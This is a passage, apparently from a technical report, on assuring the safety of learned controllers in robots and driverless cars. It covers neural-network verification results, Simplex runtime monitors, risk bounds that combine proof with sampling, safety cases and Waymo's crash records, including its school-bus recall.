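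The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test for verification tools. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 standard problems on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. In 47 of the problems the property was false, and a certifier can use the counterexample to it directly as grounds for rejection.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six sets of problems that are relevant to robots and vehicles or show how the tools perform on large networks.

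| Networks and property | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: correct advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Learned barrier functions: valid in all states | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Drone controller: stable flight | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition: same answer after camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign recognition: same answer after pixel changes | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
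| VGG16 image classifier: same answer after pixel changes | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16, the largest network in the table, was not the hardest to verify. Some of its problems alter only one pixel, which leaves few cases to consider. The range of inputs affects the difficulty at least as much as the size of the network. For the indoor recognition networks, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the camera shifts that made robot arms fail in the LIBERO-Plus retests.

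The networks that cover a whole range of physical states are tiny. The drone controller and the learned barrier functions have at most six state variables. The drone's flight dynamics are modeled by a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so the stability proofs apply to that approximation.

Training a network with verification in mind makes it easier to verify but less accurate. Kaulen contributed a set of verification problems based on image classifiers trained this way. When the guarantee had to cover changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel, the classifiers got only about 57% of ordinary images right, and α,β-CROWN could certify about 35%. Kaulen attempted 60,000 proofs with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and the 2,994 that ran out of time used almost 35 days of computing in total.

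Proof tools can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on vision transformers, a type of image network, while the runner-up reported 123. The α,β-CROWN team contributed these problems and had removed most of those with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT may just be better at these problems, though it gave ten incorrect answers on other sets.

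Rounding can also make verification tools disagree. Of the 50 problems in the adaptive cruise control set, α,β-CROWN proved 34, while two other tools found counterexamples in 17, so they must have disagreed on at least one. Such a disagreement can arise when a property holds in exact arithmetic but fails by a tiny amount on a real computer. Certifiers already have good reason to ask for tools that output their proofs, which a simpler program could then check. Ladner and colleagues list making this a requirement for tools as a longer-term goal.

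The limits are tighter for whole closed loops. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present CLIPPER, a reachability tool that tracks how the network's outputs relate to the machine's state over time, which avoids much of the overcaution in the lane example. They tested it on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables, over 10 to 50 time steps. The stated property was apparently false in four of these. CLIPPER proved the property in six of the other eight, more than any rival tool, but those six problems have only four or six state variables.

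No tool solved the remaining two, a drone with 12 state variables and a docking spacecraft with only four, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle. The tools have become much faster. On a problem with a simple wheeled vehicle, an older tool took four and a half hours, while two current tools, CLIPPER and CORA, took 79 seconds and 13 seconds. But the proofs cover only a finite series of separate time steps, so an engineer needs a further argument to cover what happens between the steps and after the last one.

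### Properties that cannot be written in pixels

A proof needs a formally stated safety property, and faster computers do not remove that requirement. Zheng and colleagues point out that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalise, and that individual pixels have no meaning a safety rule could refer to. To prove that the picking arm never closes on a hand, an engineer would need a formula that covers every image containing a hand, including hands that are gloved, blurred or half-hidden. Engineers use learned networks to recognise hands because they have no such formula.

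This is why most proofs about image networks cover small pixel changes to a single photograph. They show that the network gives the same answer for all of those changes, but people have to decide whether the answer is right. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists computing cost and the limited range of properties that engineers can express as current challenges.

One workaround is to replace the camera with a second network that generates images. A set of competition problems does this for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The image generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent all other variation in the scene, so an engineer can state properties in metres and degrees. The leading tools proved 59 of the 60 properties and refuted the other. But the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, and two numbers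 are unlikely to capture every shadow, puddle and tyre mark.

Another approach is modular reasoning, which divides the system into parts. Zheng and colleagues favour it over trying to verify a whole system at once. For example, an engineer might prove that the arm never touches a hand as long as the vision software locates the hand to within 3 centimetres. The proof can then use positions and distances and ignore pixels. However, it leaves the 3-centimetre condition unproved, so testers would have to check that condition by sampling.

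### Certifying a monitor instead of the policy

The gripper's force limiter illustrates a simpler approach. Its proof makes no assumptions about the policy, so it holds however the policy behaves. The Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to the simplex method used in Reluplex, applies this idea to whole machines. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first developed the architecture to try out new controllers on critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running.

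The Simplex architecture has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple fallback controller with proven behaviour, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor switches to the fallback when the main controller's actions might become unsafe, and switches back once the machine is safe and stable. The fallback doesn't have to do the machine's job, so a car's fallback may only be able to stop the car, as long as it does so reliably.

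Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take $\tau = 0.5$ seconds to respond and then slow it by $a = 6$ m/s². It needs this distance to stop:

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 \text{ metres}$$

The monitor has to act earlier than this, because it checks the distance only ten times a second. If the policy accelerates at the maximum of 3 m/s² between checks, the car will travel 1.5 metres and reach 15.3 m/s, from which it needs 27.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore start braking if the obstacle is less than about 28.7 metres away. If the obstacle is further away, the car will still be able to stop at the next check, whatever the policy does in between. Repeating this argument at every check proves that the car never hits a stationary obstacle that was far enough away when the monitor first detected it.

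For more complicated movements, the monitor can run a reachability analysis while the machine operates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a concrete basis for deciding when to switch. The analysis must finish before the machine has to react, so even one second is too long.

This arrangement also makes software updates easier. A developer can retrain the policy without invalidating the proof, because the proof holds whatever the policy does. The developer still has to measure how often the new policy triggers the fallback, since each intervention carries some risk.

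The proof depends on the brakes and the road. If rain reduces the available braking to 3 m/s², a car that starts braking at 28.7 metres hits the obstacle at about 36 km/h. A monitor designed to assume 3 m/s² in all weather would brake at about 48 metres, almost 20 metres earlier than necessary on a dry road. The monitor could estimate the road's grip while the car is moving, but that estimate would also need evidence.

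*GURU* (2026) mentions uses of monitors in flight control and spacecraft. The best-known example in aviation is the ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has used on its F-16 fighters since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has almost no time left to avoid it, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. Its operators and makers credit it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in a turn.

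This is good evidence that a monitor can work at high speed on a real machine. However, this monitor overrides a human pilot, and the number of lives saved does not measure how often it misses a danger.

### False alarms, shared faults and machines that cannot stop

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the car brakes hard for no reason about every 28 hours, or every 700 miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. If one in 1,000 of these stops causes the car behind to crash into it, the monitor causes a crash about every 700,000 miles. Human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's figures had one reported crash every 530,000 miles, so the false alarms alone would cause crashes at about three-quarters of the human rate.

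Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less cautious, but then it catches fewer real dangers. The designers of the F-16 system ranked avoiding interference with the pilot above preventing a crash, because pilots would not accept a system that kept taking over needlessly. A better option is to give the monitor more information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to avoid unnecessary switches.

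Shared faults are harder to notice. Suppose the picking arm's policy endangers a hand once in 10,000 picks, and the monitor misses one danger in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a hand is hurt once in ten million picks. But suppose a tenth of the dangers arise because the camera doesn't show the hand, and the monitor uses the same camera. The monitor misses all of those, and the injury rate rises about a hundredfold, to one in 100,000 picks.

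Running two copies of the same learned network doesn't help much, because both tend to make the same mistakes. *GURU* reports that the nuclear industry's main concern about shared failures is software faults common to every identical copy, and that its standard defence is to use different designs together. *Synergistic Simplex* likewise recommends different algorithms or sensors. The car's monitor could use radar and a simple rule instead of the policy's cameras. The arm's force limiter already meets this condition, since it works even when the camera is covered.

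A monitor also needs a safe state to switch to. A delivery car can usually stop safely, but not on a railway crossing. If the picking arm freezes while gripping someone's hand, it keeps squeezing, and if it opens its gripper whenever something goes wrong, it may drop a heavy item on someone. Cutting the power to a two-legged robot makes it fall over.

A drone's fallback must include both the flight to a safe landing site and the descent. Suppose the nearest site is 300 metres away and the drone is 60 metres up. At 10 m/s across and 2 m/s down, each part takes 30 seconds, so the monitor must end the mission while the battery still has at least 60 seconds of power. A headwind of 5 m/s raises this to 90 seconds. The drone must also be able to find the site throughout that time, so a fallback that relies on satellite navigation fails if the signal is lost. Zheng and colleagues suggest gentler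 options than a full stop, such as restricting where the machine may go or asking a person to take over, though a person can help only if there is enough time to understand the situation.

### Whether proofs can reach the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees from components like these to AI systems in general. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm.

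Critics accept that such proofs are possible in principle but doubt that anyone can supply an adequate world model. Proving that a household robot never injures anyone would require a model of how people move, what their bodies can withstand and what they might do with the robot. Nobody has such a model, and even perfect equations would be useless without accurate initial measurements of the room. Digital chips are far easier to model because people design them to operate on zeros and ones, but chip designers still rely on simulation for much of their testing.

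Supporters of formal guarantees reply that a world model need not be fully accurate if it errs on the side of caution. The braking proof needs only a lower limit on grip and an upper limit on delay. They also argue that testing is inadequate against attackers. Random trials estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, but an attacker will look for the one input in a billion that causes a crash. A proof covers that input if the model includes it.

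The disagreement is therefore about whether a model can be cautious enough to be true and still let the machine do its job. Suppose a cautious model assumes that any pedestrian may run in any direction at 3 m/s. Someone standing 2 metres from the car's path could enter it in 0.67 seconds. With a brake delay of 0.5 seconds, the car can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 1 m/s or less, so a car with this guarantee would have to pass everyone on the pavement at below walking pace.

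To drive faster, the car has to rely on pedestrians seldom running into the road without warning, so the safety claim depends on how often they do. He and colleagues therefore criticise methods that rely only on explicit models such as reachable sets and barrier functions. They propose representing uncertainty in the surroundings as a probability distribution and sampling from it. A proof for some situations can still be combined with a sampled estimate for the rest.

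But the critics' objection also applies to this approach, because a probability distribution over everything pedestrians might do is also a model of the world. Any failure rate from simulation depends on such a model, and the simulated crossing in California didn't include a danger that appeared on the track. Critics who reject proofs because the model might be wrong should doubt simulated failure rates for the same reason.

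Critics are right that proofs cannot yet cover whole machines in open surroundings. The largest closed loop that CLIPPER proved safe has six state variables, and no one has defined "harm" for a camera image. But proofs can still cover some parts of a physical system. The force limiter's proof depends on three or four quantities that a technician can measure in an afternoon, and it holds for every update of the policy.

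## Combining proof, simulation and sampling in one risk bound

A proof covers only the situations that engineers can model, and sampling takes too long when failures are rare. He et al. propose that engineers prove the machine is safe in as many scenarios as they can, and that testers estimate how often it fails in the rest. The aim is provable probabilistic safety, a proof that the failure rate is below the threshold $\theta$.

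The paper compares its combined approach with two alternatives: empirical evaluation, which estimates the failure rate from simulated runs alone, and provable deterministic safety, which requires a proof for every scenario. According to the paper, the combined approach is as reliable as a full proof and almost as feasible as simulation.

### The theorem

Let $\Omega$ be the region of scenarios that the proof covers. For the picking arm, it might contain every pick of a rigid box with nobody within reach, leaving soft bags, transparent packaging and nearby workers for the testers. Let $R(\phi,\pi)$ be the probability that a scenario in real use lies outside $\Omega$ and ends unsafely. The claim then has two parts:

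$$\forall x \in \Omega:\ f(x) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(\phi,\pi) < \theta$$

Suppose a share $\rho$ of real operation lies outside the region. The testers simulate $n$ scenarios from that remainder, and a share $\hat{p}$ of them fail. With hats again marking simulated behaviour, the second part of the claim holds if:

$$\rho\hat{p} + \underbrace{|R(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)-\rho\hat{p}|}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{|R(\phi,\hat\pi)-R(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)|}_{\text{error in the machine}} + \underbrace{|R(\phi,\pi)-R(\phi,\hat\pi)|}_{\text{error in the surroundings}} < \theta$$

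The sum of the observed failure rate, the sampling error, the error in modelling the machine and the error in modelling its surroundings must stay below the threshold. The two modelling errors make up the simulation gap, and the absolute values stop them from cancelling each other.

The proof is short. The real failure rate equals the observed rate plus three differences, and no difference can exceed its own absolute value. The theorem is therefore true, but it only lists the errors a certifier has to limit, without showing how to limit them.

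He and colleagues leave the factor $\rho$ out of the theorem in their main text and supply it in their supplement. Without $\rho$, the arm would need as many test runs as before.

### The picking arm at 10⁻⁴

By the zero-failure bound, showing that the arm fails less than once in 10,000 items takes about 30,000 clean trials. Suppose that a proof covers 90% of its operation, so $\rho = 0.1$. After $n$ clean runs in the remainder, the failure rate there is below $3/n$ at 95% confidence. If $g$ is the sum of the two modelling errors, the requirement becomes:

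$$0.1 \times \frac{3}{n} + g < 10^{-4}$$

| Simulation gap $g$ | Clean runs needed outside the proved region |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6,000 |
| 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | No number is enough |

A gap of 9 × 10⁻⁵ cancels the whole benefit of the proof. He and colleagues present a second theorem, which states that splitting off the proved region reduces the overall error. Their derivation shows that only the sampling error shrinks. The two gap terms stay the same because every failure already lay outside the region. Proving a larger region safe therefore reduces the number of test runs needed but doesn't make up for a poor simulator.

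The example assumes that 10% of picks fall outside the region. If the true share is 20%, 3,000 clean runs support an upper bound of only 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure rate. The example also assumes that the runs are independent and contain each kind of difficult pick in its natural proportion.

The tester must also be able to draw scenarios from the remainder alone. This is easy in simulation, but simulated picks use few resources, so avoiding 27,000 of them saves little. The saving would matter in a warehouse, but only one pick in ten there falls outside the region, so collecting 3,000 of them takes 30,000 ordinary picks. The tester can save real picks only by recognising the difficult ones in advance or staging them.

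A proof that covers 90% of picks is far from enough for the rarest harms. If the certifier allows one crushed hand in 100 million picks, the arm still needs 30 million clean runs in the remaining 10%. Reducing that to 3,000 requires a proof that covers all but one pick in 100,000. The dummy-hand trials already do this. Their proved region is every pick with no hand in the bin, and the proof is simple because the arm can't crush a hand when the bin contains none. The best candidates for $\Omega$ may be regions like this one, where the harm is physically impossible whatever the policy does.

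He and colleagues also suggest extreme value theory, which uses near misses to estimate how often crashes happen. On a road, a tester can record the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, then fit a statistical distribution to the smallest times and estimate the probability that the time falls to zero. This method needs less data than counting crashes because near misses are much more common. However, He and colleagues warn that its assumptions may fail in most practical cases. The method also depends on near misses occurring before failures. A robot arm whose camera can't see gloved hands may close on one without any earlier near misses.

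### Bounding the gap

Measuring the gap by repeating simulated picks on the real arm takes more real picks than testing without a simulator. To show that the gap is below 5 × 10⁻⁵, a tester would need about 6,000 real picks from the remainder with no failure that the simulation missed, whereas 3,000 picks with no failures at all would prove the whole claim without a simulator.

He and colleagues recommend tracing the gap to its sources in perception, decision-making and control, and refining the simulator where it is worst. For the surroundings, they suggest estimating how much more or less often each scenario occurs in reality than in the model. These are sensible ways to reduce the gap, but they don't yet give a certifier a number to put in the theorem. It would also be hard to borrow a number from other work, because the survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026)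 finds that researchers use terms such as "reality gap", "fidelity" and "realism" inconsistently.

Some newer methods produce formal bounds. *SPiDR* (2025), for example, bounds how far simulated and real responses to an action can differ, based mainly on how widely the simulated responses vary. The bound holds with high probability under stated assumptions.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator. They run the simulator repeatedly from many starting states, measure how far its average next state is from the model's prediction, and add a margin for the states between those tested. Their method allows for random variation. A controller from earlier work that ignored it crashed a small wheeled robot in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting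 point. But their bound covers only the gap between the mathematical model and the simulator, and they assume that the simulator is close to reality.

Both bounds also measure differences in movement. A one-centimetre error in the gripper's position is harmless in most picks, but it can make a pick unsafe when a finger is one centimetre away. Getting a failure rate from either bound still requires working out how often such an error would turn a safe pick into an unsafe one.

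Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid the gap terms. As in N-SCORE, the tester bets on the outcomes of real trials, but here against every possible failure rate at once. A bank of simulators sets the size of each bet before the real outcome is known. The tester rules out a failure rate when the bets against it have multiplied the stake by 20. Poor simulators lead to poor bets, which leave a wide interval of failure rates, but the interval remains valid because only real outcomes count as evidence. The interval was on average about half as wide as those from other methods, though only 10% narrower with up to ten trials.

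This helps to estimate ordinary success rates, but it can't shorten a test that a machine passes without failing. Each clean trial multiplies the stake against a failure rate $p$ by at most $1/(1-p)$. Reaching a stake of 20 therefore requires $(1-p)^n \leq 0.05$, which is the same as the zero-failure bound, so the arm would still need 30,000 picks even with perfect simulators.

### Staying inside the proved region

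The proved region adds nothing to the failure rate only if the proof holds for the real machine. Suppose the proof for rigid boxes assumes that nobody is within reach, and the sensor that checks this misses someone once in 10,000 picks. If every miss led to an injury, rigid-box picks would add 9 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate, which is nearly the whole threshold. Most misses would probably be harmless, but the tester would have to show this by sampling in the region that the proof was meant to cover.

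He and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the model and real deployment can break such proofs, and they assign the resulting failures to the part of the risk that testers measure statistically. This is logically sound, but the test runs must then include broken sensors and mistaken readings at their real frequency, and these are hard to sample.

*Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a formally verified safety monitor for an inspection robot and illustrates two further limits. The operating system underneath the monitor is not formally verified. The verification tool also can't express explicit times, so it can only verify that the robot will *eventually* do what the monitor requires, which may be too late when a robot arm is closing on a person's hand.

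A similar problem arises when He and colleagues suggest enlarging the region by proving safety in a simplified description with fewer variables, which may exclude some corner cases. If those cases still count as part of $\Omega$, the proof does not cover all of $\Omega$.

The methods also need a common description of the scenarios. If the proof defines its region by the distance between gripper and hand, and the test log records only "bin clear" or "bin blocked", nobody can tell which test runs fell outside that region. Zheng and colleagues report that researchers often develop testing, verification and run-time monitoring separately, with inconsistent assumptions and measures. They propose descriptions of objects, relations and movements that all three could use.

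He et al. say that developers must verify the system again after each software update. They suggest importance sampling to keep up with the updates, but know of no effective solution in practice. A safety monitor's proof would still hold after an update, but the measured gap between the simulated and the real machine might no longer be accurate.

No later work appears to have carried out the whole scheme. In related work on an industrial vehicle, *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) turned the results of a hazard analysis into formal safety properties and checked them against a probabilistic model. This kind of explicit model requires specifying the probability of every transition between states, which He and colleagues consider infeasible for complex open environments, but it is more plausible for a vehicle on a single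 industrial site.

For now, the claim that provable probabilistic safety is as reliable as a full proof seems overstated. The method is only as reliable as the limits on the gap, and nobody has shown how to obtain those limits at 10⁻⁴ without about as much real testing as the method was supposed to save.

### The safety case

He and colleagues criticise conventional risk assessment because different experts can reach different results. Their method can also produce disagreement, since someone has to choose the proved region, the model of the surroundings and the allowance for the gap. A safety case sets out such judgements for others to examine. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

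The author starts with a main claim, such as that the picking arm is safe to use in one warehouse. An argument divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The author also states the conditions under which the claims hold. Part of the arm's safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper's force never exceeds 50 newtons | Proof, with measurements of the motor and sensor | The sensor could stick at a low reading |
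| The arm crushes a hand at most once in 100 million picks | 3,000 clean trials with a dummy, and a count of how often hands enter the bin | The camera may react differently to a gloved hand |
| Items that slip from the gripper don't hit anyone | Inspection and impact tests of a screen around the arm | Staff may remove the screen to clear a jam |
| Updates don't undo the other claims | A proof that applies to any policy, and new dummy trials after each update | An update may change how often people reach into the bin |

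Unlike the terms of the theorem, these pieces of evidence don't need a common unit. An inspection of a screen can support a claim even though it doesn't fit naturally into a sum of probabilities. The theorem could support another claim in the same case. The drawback is that no calculation shows when the evidence is sufficient. The argument also has to explain why these four claims together make the arm safe, and it fails if the arm could hurt someone in a fifth way that nobody thought of.

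UL 4600 applies this approach to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case built from claims and lists many prompts, or topics the developer should consider. Philip Koopman, who led its development, told Underwriters Laboratories that the standard provides requirements and safety lessons to inform the contents of a safety case, while leaving flexibility for a fast-changing technology.

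The prompts were written mainly for cars and other light road vehicles, and the 2023 edition added trucks. The maker of a picking arm could follow the general method but would have to write many of the prompts itself. Even for cars, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes its requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add to the lists. Developers can also combine this standard with others, as *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) does.

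### Recording doubt

An author can list doubts next to the claims they affect, as in the table, and then answer them with evidence or leave them open for the certifier to judge. For example, trials with gloved dummies would answer the doubt about the camera. Some researchers also calculate a numerical confidence in the main claim. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four claims and the doubts are independent, the confidence that all four are true is 81%. If the doubts are related, that confidence could be from 80% to 95%.

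The calculation is easy, but there may be no good basis for the 95%, and the calculation doesn't account for missing claims. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA review, found little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually present one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. A written list of open doubts is less precise, but it shows a certifier what to investigate.

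### Confirmation bias

Someone arguing that a machine is safe may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds, examines their role in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She also worries that regulators may adopt the developer's way of thinking when they should challenge it.

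Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). The safety case contained many errors and missed the key dangers. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review found that the use of safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

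Hobbs (2015) says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that research shows an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that other critics complain of a lack of guidance on constructing good arguments and of dependence on a strong regulatory culture.

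Defenders reply that the problem isn't specific to safety cases. In the System Safety mailing list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf don't suffer from the same bias. A message in another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that companies present the same evidence for the same equipment in aviation certification and in safety-case proceedings, and reports seeing no systematic bias. This is weak reassurance, since both processes could be biased in the same way and an experienced insider might not notice.

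Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as the belief that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They add that nobody has established whether most other safety activities are effective or worth their cost either.

The critics seem right about the risk, but a calculation alone doesn't remove it. A developer who wants the arm to pass can choose a generous proved region and an optimistic gap as easily as a flattering argument. In either case, the certifier can ask people who did not build the arm to look for ways it could injure someone before they read the developer's case. If they think of the gloved hand and the developer did not, they have found a missing hazard that no confidence figure would have revealed.

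## Records of systems already in service

Some hazards that a safety case misses are discovered only after release. Service records cover the actual machine in real conditions, at the frequency with which those conditions occur, so there is no simulation gap. A large fleet also accumulates operating experience faster than any test programme. But the evidence arrives after the public has been exposed to the risk, and much of it comes from software versions no longer in use.

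Driverless cars have the largest public record, and nearly all the usable data comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required operators to report crashes but not mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo is the only large operator that publishes its mileage in detail.

### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its figures count every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault:

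| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Chance alone could easily produce three crashes if the long-run average were one or eight. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction is about 85% to 99%.

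Waymo's cars do best at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. Rear-end collisions were much closer to the expected number, at 88 against 169, and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections. The figures for later miles are company updates that use the same method.

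The researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles and counting crashes would make the human rate look too low. They then give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Finally, they raise the injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the injury benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%.

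The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also does not correct for unreported crashes in the two more severe categories, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They excluded about a quarter, for example because a human was driving, and judged only 22% of the rest to be possibly reportable.

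That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, the two sets of figures compare as follows, in crashes per million miles:

| Area | Waymo's analysis (to June 2026) | Teoh and colleagues (2021–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 against 1.95 (−71%) | 0.25 against 1.33 (−81%) |
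| San Francisco | 0.67 against 6.71 (−90%) | 0.31 against 1.27 (−76%) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 against 2.49 (−65%) | 0.39 against 1.73 (−77%) |
| All areas | 0.67 against 3.77 (−82%) | 0.28 against 1.49 (−81%) |

The overall reductions almost match, but Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is more than five times as high as that of Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards busy central streets, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Weighting by location is fairer in principle, but it makes a single city's result depend heavily on a model.

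Insurance claims offer another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with drivers of the newest cars. Waymo worked on that analysis with the insurer Swiss Re, so it is not fully independent.

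Teoh and colleagues accept that Waymo's crash rate is lower than the human average, but they dispute that this makes the cars "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and nearly half of the crashed Waymo vehicles had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Some of their comparisons are also inconclusive because they include too few crashes. For crashes with cyclists, they found a Waymo rate 1.19 times the human one, but this was based on three crashes, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69.

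They also warn that the results may not apply to new cities or other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every operator by comparing the mix of crash types, but this does not show how often any of them crash.

### Whether deaths can be compared yet

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among driverless cars. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over their 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. The absence of fatal crashes was therefore weak evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers.

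At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. The Arizona news article *Data* describes one from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car. This crash counts because the human figures also include crashes that were someone else's fault. If it is the only one, cars no safer than human drivers would have a count that low about 2% of the time. With a second fatal crash, that rises to 6%. Comparison with human drivers is becoming possible, but one or two crashes can still change the result.

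Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could double its recorded mileage in around 16 months. However, that mileage goes back to 2020 and covers many versions of the software, so it is better evidence about how Waymo develops and releases software than about the version now on the road.

### School buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the bus has finished loading. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but drove on before loading had finished.

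Waymo explained why its cars could drive past school buses they were waiting for in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could wrongly classify a waiting Waymo car as blocking the school bus, and make it drive past to clear the road.

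Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The school district found the problem separately. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that an incident in Atlanta led the district to check its bus-camera footage, and it eventually counted 20 illegal passes since August. The public might have heard much less about the problem without those cameras.

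Earlier testing could have covered this. Stopped school buses are common, the law is clear, and a tester can stage the situation in a car park. But the test has to continue after the car stops, because a tester who ends it at that point will record a pass. The Michigan test of 14 driving skills does not include a school bus.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, but its cars kept passing school buses illegally. School Transportation News reports that the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in December, and that two or three more violations followed. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students travel to and from school, but Waymo refused.

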